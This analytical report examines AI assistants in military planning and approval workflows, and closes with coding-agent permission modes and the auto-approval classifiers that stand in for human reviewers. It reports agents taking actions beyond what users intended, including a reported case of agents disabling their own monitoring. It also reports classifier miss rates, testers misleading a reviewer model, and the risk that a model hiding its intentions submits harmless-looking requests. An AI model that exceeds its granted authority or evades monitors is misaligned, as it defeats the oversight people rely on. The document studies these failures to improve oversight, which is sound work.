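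If an order keeps changing during review, a commander may approve a version that nobody has read. For example, a commander might start reading at 1800, when the order is for 300 shells, and press "send" at 1804, after a new fire plan has raised it to 380 and moved the delivery to another road. The software should therefore freeze the version under review and, if a newer one appears, show what has changed. Binding the approval to the exact content, as Kodathala and colleagues propose, would prevent the software from sending a different version.

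Delivery is the hardest step to automate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that planners must coordinate with everyone involved, including commanders whose ground the ammunition will cross, such as the cavalry squadron's in the convoy case. They also acknowledge that parcel companies do not deliver in contested areas. Parcel software can find the fastest road to a depot, but it has never had to account for whether sentries along the way expect the truck.

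The proposed system does not exist yet, and the paper proposing it describes the data as a bigger obstacle than the software. Stanley made a similar point in September, saying that the Pentagon was good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains. Until the Pentagon gets better at this, continuously updated orders would be based mostly on estimates.

### Seventy-two hours to plan a day of flying

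The second proposal concerns the air tasking cycle, in which a headquarters plans each day's air attacks. Its main product, the air tasking order, lists every mission for a 24-hour period, with aircraft, targets, times, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling. The plan routinely covers hundreds of targets and takes about three days to produce, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. One of the two CSET authors saw how much the wait frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to strike a few dozen known targets sooner.

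The table follows the joint timeline that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco analyse, counting back from the start of the flying day.

| Stage | Hours before flying | Length | Main product | Expected effect of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Directive for air operations | Outside the proposal |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | Prioritised target list | One shared record replaces spreadsheets and slides |
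| Choice of weapons, then allocation of aircraft | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Master air attack plan | People still choose weapons; allocation falls from 12–18 hours to a few |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Air tasking order and supporting instructions | Only the time needed for review and approval remains |
| Execution | From 0 | 24 hours | Missions flown | Outside the proposal |

A sixth activity, assessing the results, continues throughout. The 12 hours between the finished order and the first flights presumably give squadrons time to prepare.

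The paper says that the steps it aims to speed up take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure seems to come from adding the lengths of the stages, which counts their overlap twice. Those stages span 48 hours, from 60 to 12 hours before flying.

Most of the expected time saving comes from allocation, in which planners assign aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers to each mission. One late target can disrupt the whole plan, because moving an aircraft to it leaves a gap in another mission and may require a different tanker at a different time. People can rarely work through these consequences before the deadline. An algorithm could produce a new schedule in minutes, and the authors expect the step to take a few hours with review and revision. The current figure of 12 to 18 hours comes from a 2005 dissertation, though the authors found a similar timeline in the Air Force's 2024 manual. The figure of a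 few hours is an estimate, because nobody has built the complete system.

They give no new total for the cycle. If allocation took three hours and order production took one, the cycle would be 14 to 20 hours shorter, provided nothing else delayed it.

Under the proposal, language models would write only the instructions that accompany the order and the versions that allied countries may read. Established scheduling methods would allocate the aircraft, which is sensible because a scheduling program can guarantee that no tanker is in two places at once, while a language model can't. The proposal therefore shows better how automation would change a staff's timetable than how a staff assistant would perform.

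### When only review is left

These savings change which part of the work looks slow. Suppose that allocation now takes 15 hours, of which people spend 13 building the plan and two checking it. If *g* is the time to generate a plan and *r* the time to review it, then review takes up this share of the total:

r / (g + r) = 2 / (13 + 2) ≈ 13%

If software generates the plan in ten minutes and the review still takes two hours, the review's share of the total time rises to about 92%. Halving the review would then save nearly half of the total time, compared with one hour in fifteen before. A commander who wants the plan sooner would have almost no other step to shorten.

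Two hours is already short for this review. If four people split 300 targets, they would have 96 seconds for each one, or 48 seconds if the review time were halved.

The number of plans may also grow. A commander can't ask for many versions of a plan that takes 15 hours to build, but if it takes ten minutes, every new target could lead to another version. Five new versions in a night, each needing a two-hour review, would add ten hours of checking. The staff could save time by reviewing only the changes, but the schedule is so interconnected that a small change to one mission may matter because of an unchanged detail in another.

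Planners who build the plan by hand also make checks that the timetable does not record. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that needs a particular long-range missile. The software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but the data does not include whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile. At present, a planner would learn this by calling the squadron. Once the software has filled in the schedule, a reviewer has had no reason to call and has to think of the question unprompted.

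Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks. They warn that leaders who see how fast the software moves and combines information may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still require. They write that AI does not speed up every step equally, and that cutting people and time could weaken human control and leave a force less able to cope when the software fails. They also expect officers to cross-check less if they believe the system already does it.

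Their list of benefits shows how easily this could happen. They want the freed time and people to support better review, and they point out that a staff could use faster planning to examine more options. But they also count needing fewer people as a benefit in allocation and order production, and suggest that people no longer needed for "review and coordination" could move to other jobs. The officers who built the plans by hand are the people best able to find mistakes in them and to take over if the software failed. The authors recommend well-designed screens, training, certification and continued testing as remedies, but do not propose a minimum number of reviewers or length of review.

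The existing timeline offers no such protection either. It sets deadlines for documents: the target list 36 hours before flying, the attack plan at about 24, and the order at 12. Staff have had time to check these documents because writing them took so long. A headquarters that adopts the software could reserve a fixed period for review in the new timeline, assign named officers to it, and set the system to block the order's release until that period ends. The headquarters would give up some of the promised speed, and a commander in a hurry would have to shorten the review through a decision that others could see and question.

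## Draft-only assistants: a brigade exercise and GenAI.mil

Reserving time for review helps keep people working on the content of an order, and so does the draft tier, which keeps the assistant out of the official system. Two American cases show the draft tier in use. In one, a brigade staff used AI tools to write orders during a training exercise. This closely resembles the work of a staff assistant, but without a real enemy. The other is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. It has far more users, but they mostly do office work on unclassified networks, so it is better evidence about permissions and habits than about combat orders.

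### From a spoken plan to a draft order

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army brigades rehearse large battles. Three captains on its staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, described the planning in an article for the Modern War Institute:

1. The staff gave the division's order to a tool that listed the brigade's tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. People checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour.
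2. A second tool sorted the documents into a draft analysis of the mission. The staff judged which tasks were essential, what to assume and which risks mattered.
3. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out possible courses of action at the map, without AI.
4. In the twelfth hour, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complex defence, covering terrain, routes, objectives and what to do if things changed. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. This took 20 minutes, and a transcription tool recorded it.
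5. Another tool turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's operation order, in the Army's format. The draft was ready 30 minutes later.
6. AI tools also drafted timelines and the tables that show which unit does what and when, and helped keep these consistent as the plan changed.

The brigade's executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early. This is a good use of an assistant because a bad question wastes only a minute. In the convoy case, asking "who else is on Route Cedar?" would have been enough to get the cavalry squadron mentioned.

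The brigade kept AI out of the third step on purpose, and the captains call this the most important finding of the exercise. People also wrote the commander's intent, authorised fires, accepted risk and signed the orders.

The brigade produced three orders this way, each in about 23 hours. The captains say most brigades are much slower in such exercises, but they don't say how long a comparable order takes to write without AI. They were also judging their own work, and one of them was the brigade's innovation officer. By an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. An order that takes 23 hours meets that rule if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the brigade receives its mission.

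Talking and drafting took 50 minutes, or about 4% of the 23 hours. If the order in the example took the usual time, roughly ten hours passed between the first draft and the finished order. The captains do not say how much of that time went to corrections, meetings or further planning, so their account does not show how long checking took. A faster drafting tool would have saved half an hour at most.

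### The errors that section chiefs caught

The AI output looked professional but contained serious mistakes. The captains list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their movement) and invented names for other map markings. Some calculated travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. An error of that size could ruin the convoy order, in which the trucks must leave exactly one hour earlier than planned.

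According to the captains, the staff section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as already checked. The captains credit training and discipline. They don't say how many errors there were, and nobody seems to have checked the published orders against the transcripts for any the chiefs missed.

The section chiefs probably also had an advantage in catching mistakes because the staff had just worked out the plan and described it aloud, so a misplaced phase line contradicted something they already knew. When an assistant compiles the convoy's list of recipients from the database, its readers have no such knowledge to check the list against. The exercise is therefore good evidence for letting an assistant write up a plan that people have made, but weaker evidence that the same people would catch mistakes in a plan the assistant had made.

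The captains want a brigade to have named checkers for each type of product, version control and one authoritative copy of each document before it adopts any AI tool. They think AI makes a brigade without these worse off. They also want the limits on AI written into standing procedures before the pressure of an operation begins. But their proposed ban on AI writing the commander's intent has a gap, because it applies only where no person explicitly validates the text. A tired commander could validate an intent that a model had written, which the brigade itself avoided.

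The tools also had favourable conditions, since they ran on an unclassified network with a good connection. The captains warn that commercial models in distant data centres may be unavailable in combat, and they advise staffs to rehearse planning without them.

### When the plan starts with the machine

Two exercises at the U.S. Army War College show what can happen when people ask an AI assistant for the answer first. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes one on 18 July 2025, in which a team of officers on a theatre staff course played a wargame set in the Pacific. They could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the instructors discouraged them from using it at the outset, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

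The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team adjusted late and nearly lost. They call the effect anchoring, in which people's later thinking stays close to a first proposal even after they have seen its faults.

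The draft tier offers little protection against this. It limits write access, which prevents an assistant from acting without permission, but here people chose to act on the assistant's advice. Donovan changed nothing in any official system, and the officers were free to discard its plan. Having to retype the text would have made them reread it, but not think of a different plan.

The other exercise, on 1 July, had a different result. Army strategists in training proposed U.S. policy after a Chinese cyber attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. But neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan, which the lead instructor thought essential. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. That is too strong a conclusion from one exercise, since the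 students also missed Taiwan, which neither their papers nor the scenario mentioned. GPT-4o is also old, and much stronger models have replaced it.

The finding about people will probably hold true for longer than the finding about the model, though the evidence for both is thin. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". They recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting the software, as the brigade did with its courses of action. A headquarters could easily enforce this by withholding the assistant's proposals until the staff has entered its own outline.

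Anchoring would matter even more for Thunderforge, a project to help theatre commands, which run operations across whole regions, draft and test their plans. A theatre plan shapes the orders of every headquarters below it, so a bad assumption in the first draft can reach many staffs that never saw the alternatives. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, and the first intended users were the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In its January 2026 white paper, the company said its planning system for the Pentagon was still under development.

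### A hundred thousand agents in five weeks

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In March it added Agent Designer, which lets people build an agent by describing its task in plain language. *Gemini for Government*, written for Google by Kelly (2026), describes the agents as tools for unclassified work, such as drafting award submissions or breaking a project into a checklist. *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, describes an Air Force workshop that taught an even narrower kind of agent, which answers questions from a single document, such as the rules on dress. Such an agent could make answers consistent across the force, but it could also spread the same misreading of the rules.

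By mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents and run over 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average agent had run about 11 times. An official said users were running 180,000 sessions a week. The platform had more than 1.3 million active users at the time, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). So at most one user in seven ran an agent in a typical week, and many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers soon abandoned.

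Later figures are larger but harder to reconcile. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September another official counted 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform and about half a million who used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). The same week, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a weekly count higher than Harper's all-time total. The officials may have counted different things. None of the figures measures how many people read a draft carefully before using it.

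Some of the most popular agents draft lessons-learned reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense described these as drafts because a person should review them before submitting them. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the software checks whether this review has happened, so it is a rule for users to follow. An agent with no write permissions can still do harm through a staff estimate that never enters an order system. If the estimate overstates the fuel on hand and the commander believes it, the next day's attack may stall.

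Training lags behind use. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for courses, with more on a waiting list. Those 50,000 are about 3% of the users he claimed.

### Which systems the agents can change

None of the official announcements names a system outside GenAI.mil that an agent can write to. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promises agents that perform multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and work for whole teams, but a program could do all of this without leaving its own workspace. When the department added ChatGPT in August, its release listed chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, with more features to follow. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reports that a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned filling out travel forms, which an assistant could do without submitting them.

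The clearest evidence comes from one user, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and built an agent that writes a news brief on personnel recovery every morning. In *Improved but incomplete*, an opinion piece DefenseScoop published after the launch of Agent Designer, he complains that the agent could not email the brief to him or his team. It could read only public sources and files he uploaded, and had no access to email or SharePoint, the document-sharing system many offices use. If his account is right, the agents were at the draft tier, or at the read tier when they only summarised.

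Read access has grown since then. The Pentagon's AI office announced that in June it began moving its search tool for more than 50,000 policy documents into GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). The move gives users many more documents to search but does not let agents change them.

Two routes around the limit already exist. The first is the platform's programming interface, which lets other software send text to the models and receive their answers. Schaeffer found the interface unreliable, but when it works, the outside software controls what happens to each answer. If that software can send email, it may send a GenAI.mil draft that no one has read, even though Agent Designer still has no email tool.

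The second route is to have an agent draft a program. An unofficial guide by jeranaias (2026) gives users instructions for agents that design SharePoint lists and automated workflows for Microsoft's office software. The agent only writes the design, and a person imports it and completes the set-up by hand. The finished workflow may then send notifications every time somebody changes an entry, so approving the draft once is much like giving a standing approval for the program's later actions.

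The workflow at least follows fixed rules, as AFATDS does, so its owner can test it. Some mistakes are obvious because the program fails. The guide warns that the model invents functions that don't exist in Microsoft's formula language. It also warns that a query can silently return only part of the data. If a supply office had a list of 3,000 vehicles and the formula examined only the first 2,000, the report would look complete but leave out a third of the vehicles.

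### What the security authorisation covers

The agents are authorised at Impact Level 5, the highest level for systems that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. Vincent explains that the Pentagon uses these levels to check that cloud services are safe and comply with its policies. A logistics officer may therefore upload an internal maintenance report that could not be shared with a public chatbot.

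The authorisation does not cover secret or top secret material, so a brigade could not use the platform for a classified order. The details of a coming operation are usually secret, which makes the popular staff-estimate agents less useful in war than they sound. Harper reports that the Pentagon plans to bring the same kinds of model to its classified networks. The assistants would then be much closer to real orders, and a headquarters would need to decide their permissions again.

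Secure storage also doesn't make an answer correct. An official told Breaking Defense that the authorisation demonstrates "rigorous security controls", and that a framework sets clear operational boundaries. Those controls can keep the maintenance report from leaking, but they don't stop an agent from misreading it. Another official praised the team that tests the safety and reliability of AI workflows, but users built about 3,000 agents a day in the first weeks, too many for any central team to examine each one properly.

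### Rules for agents and rules for weapons

The main policy behind this expansion is the AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, in which the Department of War (2026) ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The memo's seven leading projects include GenAI.mil, a playbook for building office agents quickly and securely, and agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The unclassified text sets no permission tiers and does not mention human review of agents' output.

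The memo is much more specific about speed. The department's AI office must measure how fast it deploys the leading projects and report monthly. Future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and on their effect on missions. A board that meets monthly may waive requirements that no statute imposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the memo, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An office that adds a careful review step to its agent may therefore score worse on the department's measures, unless the measure of mission effect also accounts for errors.

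Hegseth also wants the Pentagon to start using new models within 30 days of their public release. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks, so the target is ambitious. If the Pentagon meets it, staffs will much more often have to get used to a new model's mistakes, as Maven's users do after a change of model.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so its requirements for testing and for a means of human intervention, which AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises, do not cover an agent that drafts a staff estimate. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* makes the broader criticism that the directive does not regulate the use of AI or set specific tests for it.

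On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A week later U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or curtail commanders' judgment over the use of force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition, under which the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would itself count as a weapon system. That might bring parts of Maven under the directive, but it would not affect the fuel convoy or most uses of GenAI.mil, where permissions would still depend on whoever configures the agent.

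### Is drafting too slow?

Officials often describe how much time drafting with AI assistants saves. The published claims vary considerably in quality, and none separates out the time people spent checking the drafts.

| Source | Claim | Basis | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern War Institute | A brigade order took about 23 hours with AI | Participants' account of an exercise | Time for a similar order without AI |
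| DefenseScoop | A report to Congress could take 5 hours instead of 200 | Michael's illustration | A real report that somebody timed |
| Nextgov | Drafting statements of work fell "from weeks to hours" | One laboratory director's experience, passed on by the department | How long people spent correcting the drafts |
| CDAO | Many tasks fell from months to days | Official announcement | Which tasks, and how anyone measured them |
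| DefenseScoop | A user has to deliver an agent's daily brief by hand | His own experience | How many minutes this costs |

Only Schaeffer's complaint concerns delay caused by the draft tier. He also describes copying text out of the platform and building spreadsheets by hand, because the platform could not produce a spreadsheet file. Better file downloads would remove much of this annoyance, and they need no permission to write to other systems. The other claims, if true, show that an assistant can save a lot of time when it only drafts.

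The last manual step takes up a larger share of the time for short orders than for long ones. Suppose moving a full brigade order into the official system takes an hour. That is about 4% of 23 hours, and a commander would hardly notice if the step were removed. For a half-page FRAGORD, suppose the assistant writes the draft in one minute, an officer reads it in three and a clerk enters it in four. Entry then takes half of the total time, so the staff will want to remove it, although somebody choosing the recipients by hand might remember to include the cavalry squadron. The case for staging is therefore strongest for short orders that a headquarters sends often, and it would be easy to measure how long entry really takes.

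Officials argue for more speed on other grounds. At a conference in the spring, two leaders of the Pentagon's AI office spoke of a race with adversaries, and one said he was "on team 'Go Fast'". Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, described the platform's development from a chat window to something that "can run tasks on its own". In these statements, the officials describe what they want but cite no order or report that arrived too late because a person had to move the draft. In a small example of the reverse, the team in the War College game got its plan quickly and then spent half an hour finding out that it would not work.

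A shortage of people may create more pressure to let assistants do more than draft than any measured delay does. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, recalls that after a team lost staff, he told it to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil. A week later, the team called the report its best in five years. Glassman said that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for such gains, and that staff were under pressure to use the tools. The report may well have been excellent, but a smaller team has fewer people to check the next one and may welcome an assistant that submits it for them.

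## Coding agents: from asking each time to automatic approval

Coding agents are language models that read a program's files, edit them and run commands on the programmer's computer. Civilian programmers have already had to choose how much these agents may do without asking, and the companies that make the agents have counted those choices. Nobody has published approval data on a similar scale from a military headquarters. The coding data are good evidence of how people respond to a stream of approval requests, but weaker evidence of what is safe, because programmers can test code before anyone depends on it and can undo many mistakes. Most of the figures also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents.

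### Four ways to run a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer similar choices under different names. Codex relies on a sandbox, a restricted area that the agent needs permission to leave, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Claude Code | Codex | Nearest permission tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Searches files and proposes a plan | Plan mode | Read-only sandbox, approvals off | Read |
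| Ask before each change | Reads; edits and commands wait | Manual | Read-only sandbox, approval on request | Staging |
| Approve a class of actions | Edits project files, or runs commands that match a rule | "acceptEdits", or an allow-rule | "Workspace-write" sandbox, or a prefix rule | Draft for edits, sending for commands |
| Run without asking | Everything | "bypassPermissions" | Full Access | Sending |

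An edit in the project folder resembles a draft, because it usually reaches other people only after somebody merges it into the shared version of the program. A command, however, can take effect at once, for example by deleting a database. Most of what these agents do is closer to drafting. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. Only the other 720 resemble an assistant reaching into an official system.

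*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded Claude Code as read-only unless the user explicitly approved an edit or command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in August 2026 the company made "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The change in effect gave the agent more authority to act without asking wherever users had not chosen another setting. Administrators can fix the mode for their whole organisation, and a headquarters that bought such a product would need to do so before the first update.

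### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The August announcement put the figure at 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference does not show that users became less careful.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

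OpenAI's staff had similar habits. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority who allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent without restrictions. All these rules are standing approvals, and the people who wrote them probably thought they were narrower. An officer who permits "any message to the support battalion" makes the same mistake.

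Experienced users tend to give coding agents more freedom than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, with data into early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The researchers interpret this as a gradual build-up of trust, but note that the software asked about every action by default at the time, so some newcomers may have wanted to give the agent more freedom but not yet changed the setting. People who disliked the agent had probably also stopped using it long before their 750th session.

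### Careless consent or sound requests?

A programmer who reads a hundred requests and refuses the only three bad ones has the same 97% approval rate as one who reads none and refuses three by accident. Most prompts concern routine commands, such as running a test, and Anthropic accepts that most are probably safe, but it still thinks such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex.

As evidence, the company points out that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to refuse some things. But a plan gives them more to dislike than a single command does, and a programmer may reject one because it uses an unfamiliar library, so we should expect even careful people to reject single commands less often. The allow-rules are more troubling because they have already removed many routine commands, so the remaining prompts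 should on average deserve a closer look.

Better records would distinguish between the two explanations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording approval times and rejections, as Braga and colleagues also propose, along with how often people edit a proposal, whether the screen displays its consequences, and how good the reviews in a sample were. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a material error, with software ready to block them before they take effect. If reviewers approve these, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest. A brigade could plant a convoy order that leaves out a unit along the route and log whether the approver opens the map.

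Anthropic has run a large test of this kind. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

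This is good evidence for careless consent, but with a large reservation because the testers had no code of their own to lose. They had less reason to read carefully than a programmer with a live database or an officer with trucks on the road. For a headquarters, the fall within a session matters more than the average, because one night shift could easily bring 50 requests. Reviewers in laboratory research show similar lapses under other conditions.

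Auto mode and the human testers also made many of the same mistakes. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them, so 110 would still have passed if both had been required to approve. A headquarters therefore shouldn't assume that an officer reviewing the commands a screening model approves will catch whatever the model misses.

Evidence from real projects is less direct but independent of the vendors. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, with data up to September 2026. Users kept 65% of the lines the agent produced when it wrote practically all the code, compared with 56% when people and the agent shared the writing. The researchers say the higher figure could mean better output or less scrutiny.

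Less scrutiny is the more likely explanation, because users kept more of the agents' work even though it contained more flaws. In the security scan, code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people shared the writing. However, the projects may differ in other ways, and the developers volunteered to publish their logs, so they are unlikely to be typical.

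### From checking each step to watching

Anthropic interprets the growth of automatic approval more favourably. In its data, people with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced people did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. The company's explanation is that newcomers who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that people need to be able to intervene when necessary, and that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

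This argument has some merit, since an operations officer who no longer has to approve sixty fuel reports has more time for one doubtful convoy. But the interruption figures support it only modestly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones, and even they leave the agent alone in about 91 of every 100 turns.

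Interruptions per turn may also be the wrong measure, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can do more in each turn. Suppose a newcomer's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain twenty. Over 100 turns, the newcomer interrupts five times in 500 actions (1%) and the experienced user nine times in 2,000 (0.45%). By this measure, the experienced user supervises the agent less closely. Anthropic does not publish the figures needed to calculate the real rates.

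Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

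In the public projects that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over the months of the study. In 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. They were clearly paying attention, but most of their supervision came too late to prevent an action. That does little damage when the agent can simply rewrite a file. But a user who supervised an assistant at the sending tier in the same way would read a convoy order after the drivers had received it.

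A headquarters also cannot rely on the agent to stop and ask. Anthropic reported that, on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, much less often than they had expected from Anthropic's figures.

### A second model in the approver's place

Auto mode is Anthropic's answer to prompts that people no longer read. Anthropic describes how an action passes through it:

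1. Reading, searching and similar harmless operations run at once, as do commands covered by the user's narrow rules. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the programmer can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow the action. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
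4. If the filter objects, the model considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning.
5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and must find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns the decision to a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps hostile instructions in a document away from the classifier. But it also means the classifier can't always tell whether the agent found a name in a record or made it up.

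Anthropic published these error rates with the original design:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

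The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

When harmful actions are rare, even a 0.4% false alarm rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose that ten of 10,000 actions are harmful. At these rates, the classifier would block about eight of them, miss two and block about forty harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Programmers can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But if a headquarters sent every block to an officer, the officer would have good reason to start approving the blocked actions without checking them.

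In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to a program, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Commanders often use similar phrases, such as "Sort out the fuel for tonight", which might or might not authorise a new route through the cavalry squadron's ground. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) names a remedy in its title, and scoped write access would provide it by telling the classifier what the commander has authorised. Agents can make the same error. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as wider permission than anyone intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled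 their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of the 720 actions it checked. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped for the user, so a person had to decide three times instead of 720. On a sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, so it missed nearly one in ten.

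The 99.1% figure is ambiguous in the same way as the human approval rate, because it measures agreement with people who may have approved requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

Later tests of auto mode gave better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two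 groups may have been doing different work. Still, the result suggests that ordinary manual approval was not protecting people very well.

### What an approver cannot learn from the text

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Shall We Approve?* and found a smaller benefit. They used 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to satisfy a request would cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks without any approval and in 14.8% with auto mode. The share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, and they ran auto mode in different surrounding software from the test without approval. Their results are therefore better evidence about the design than about how well Anthropic's own models perform in it.

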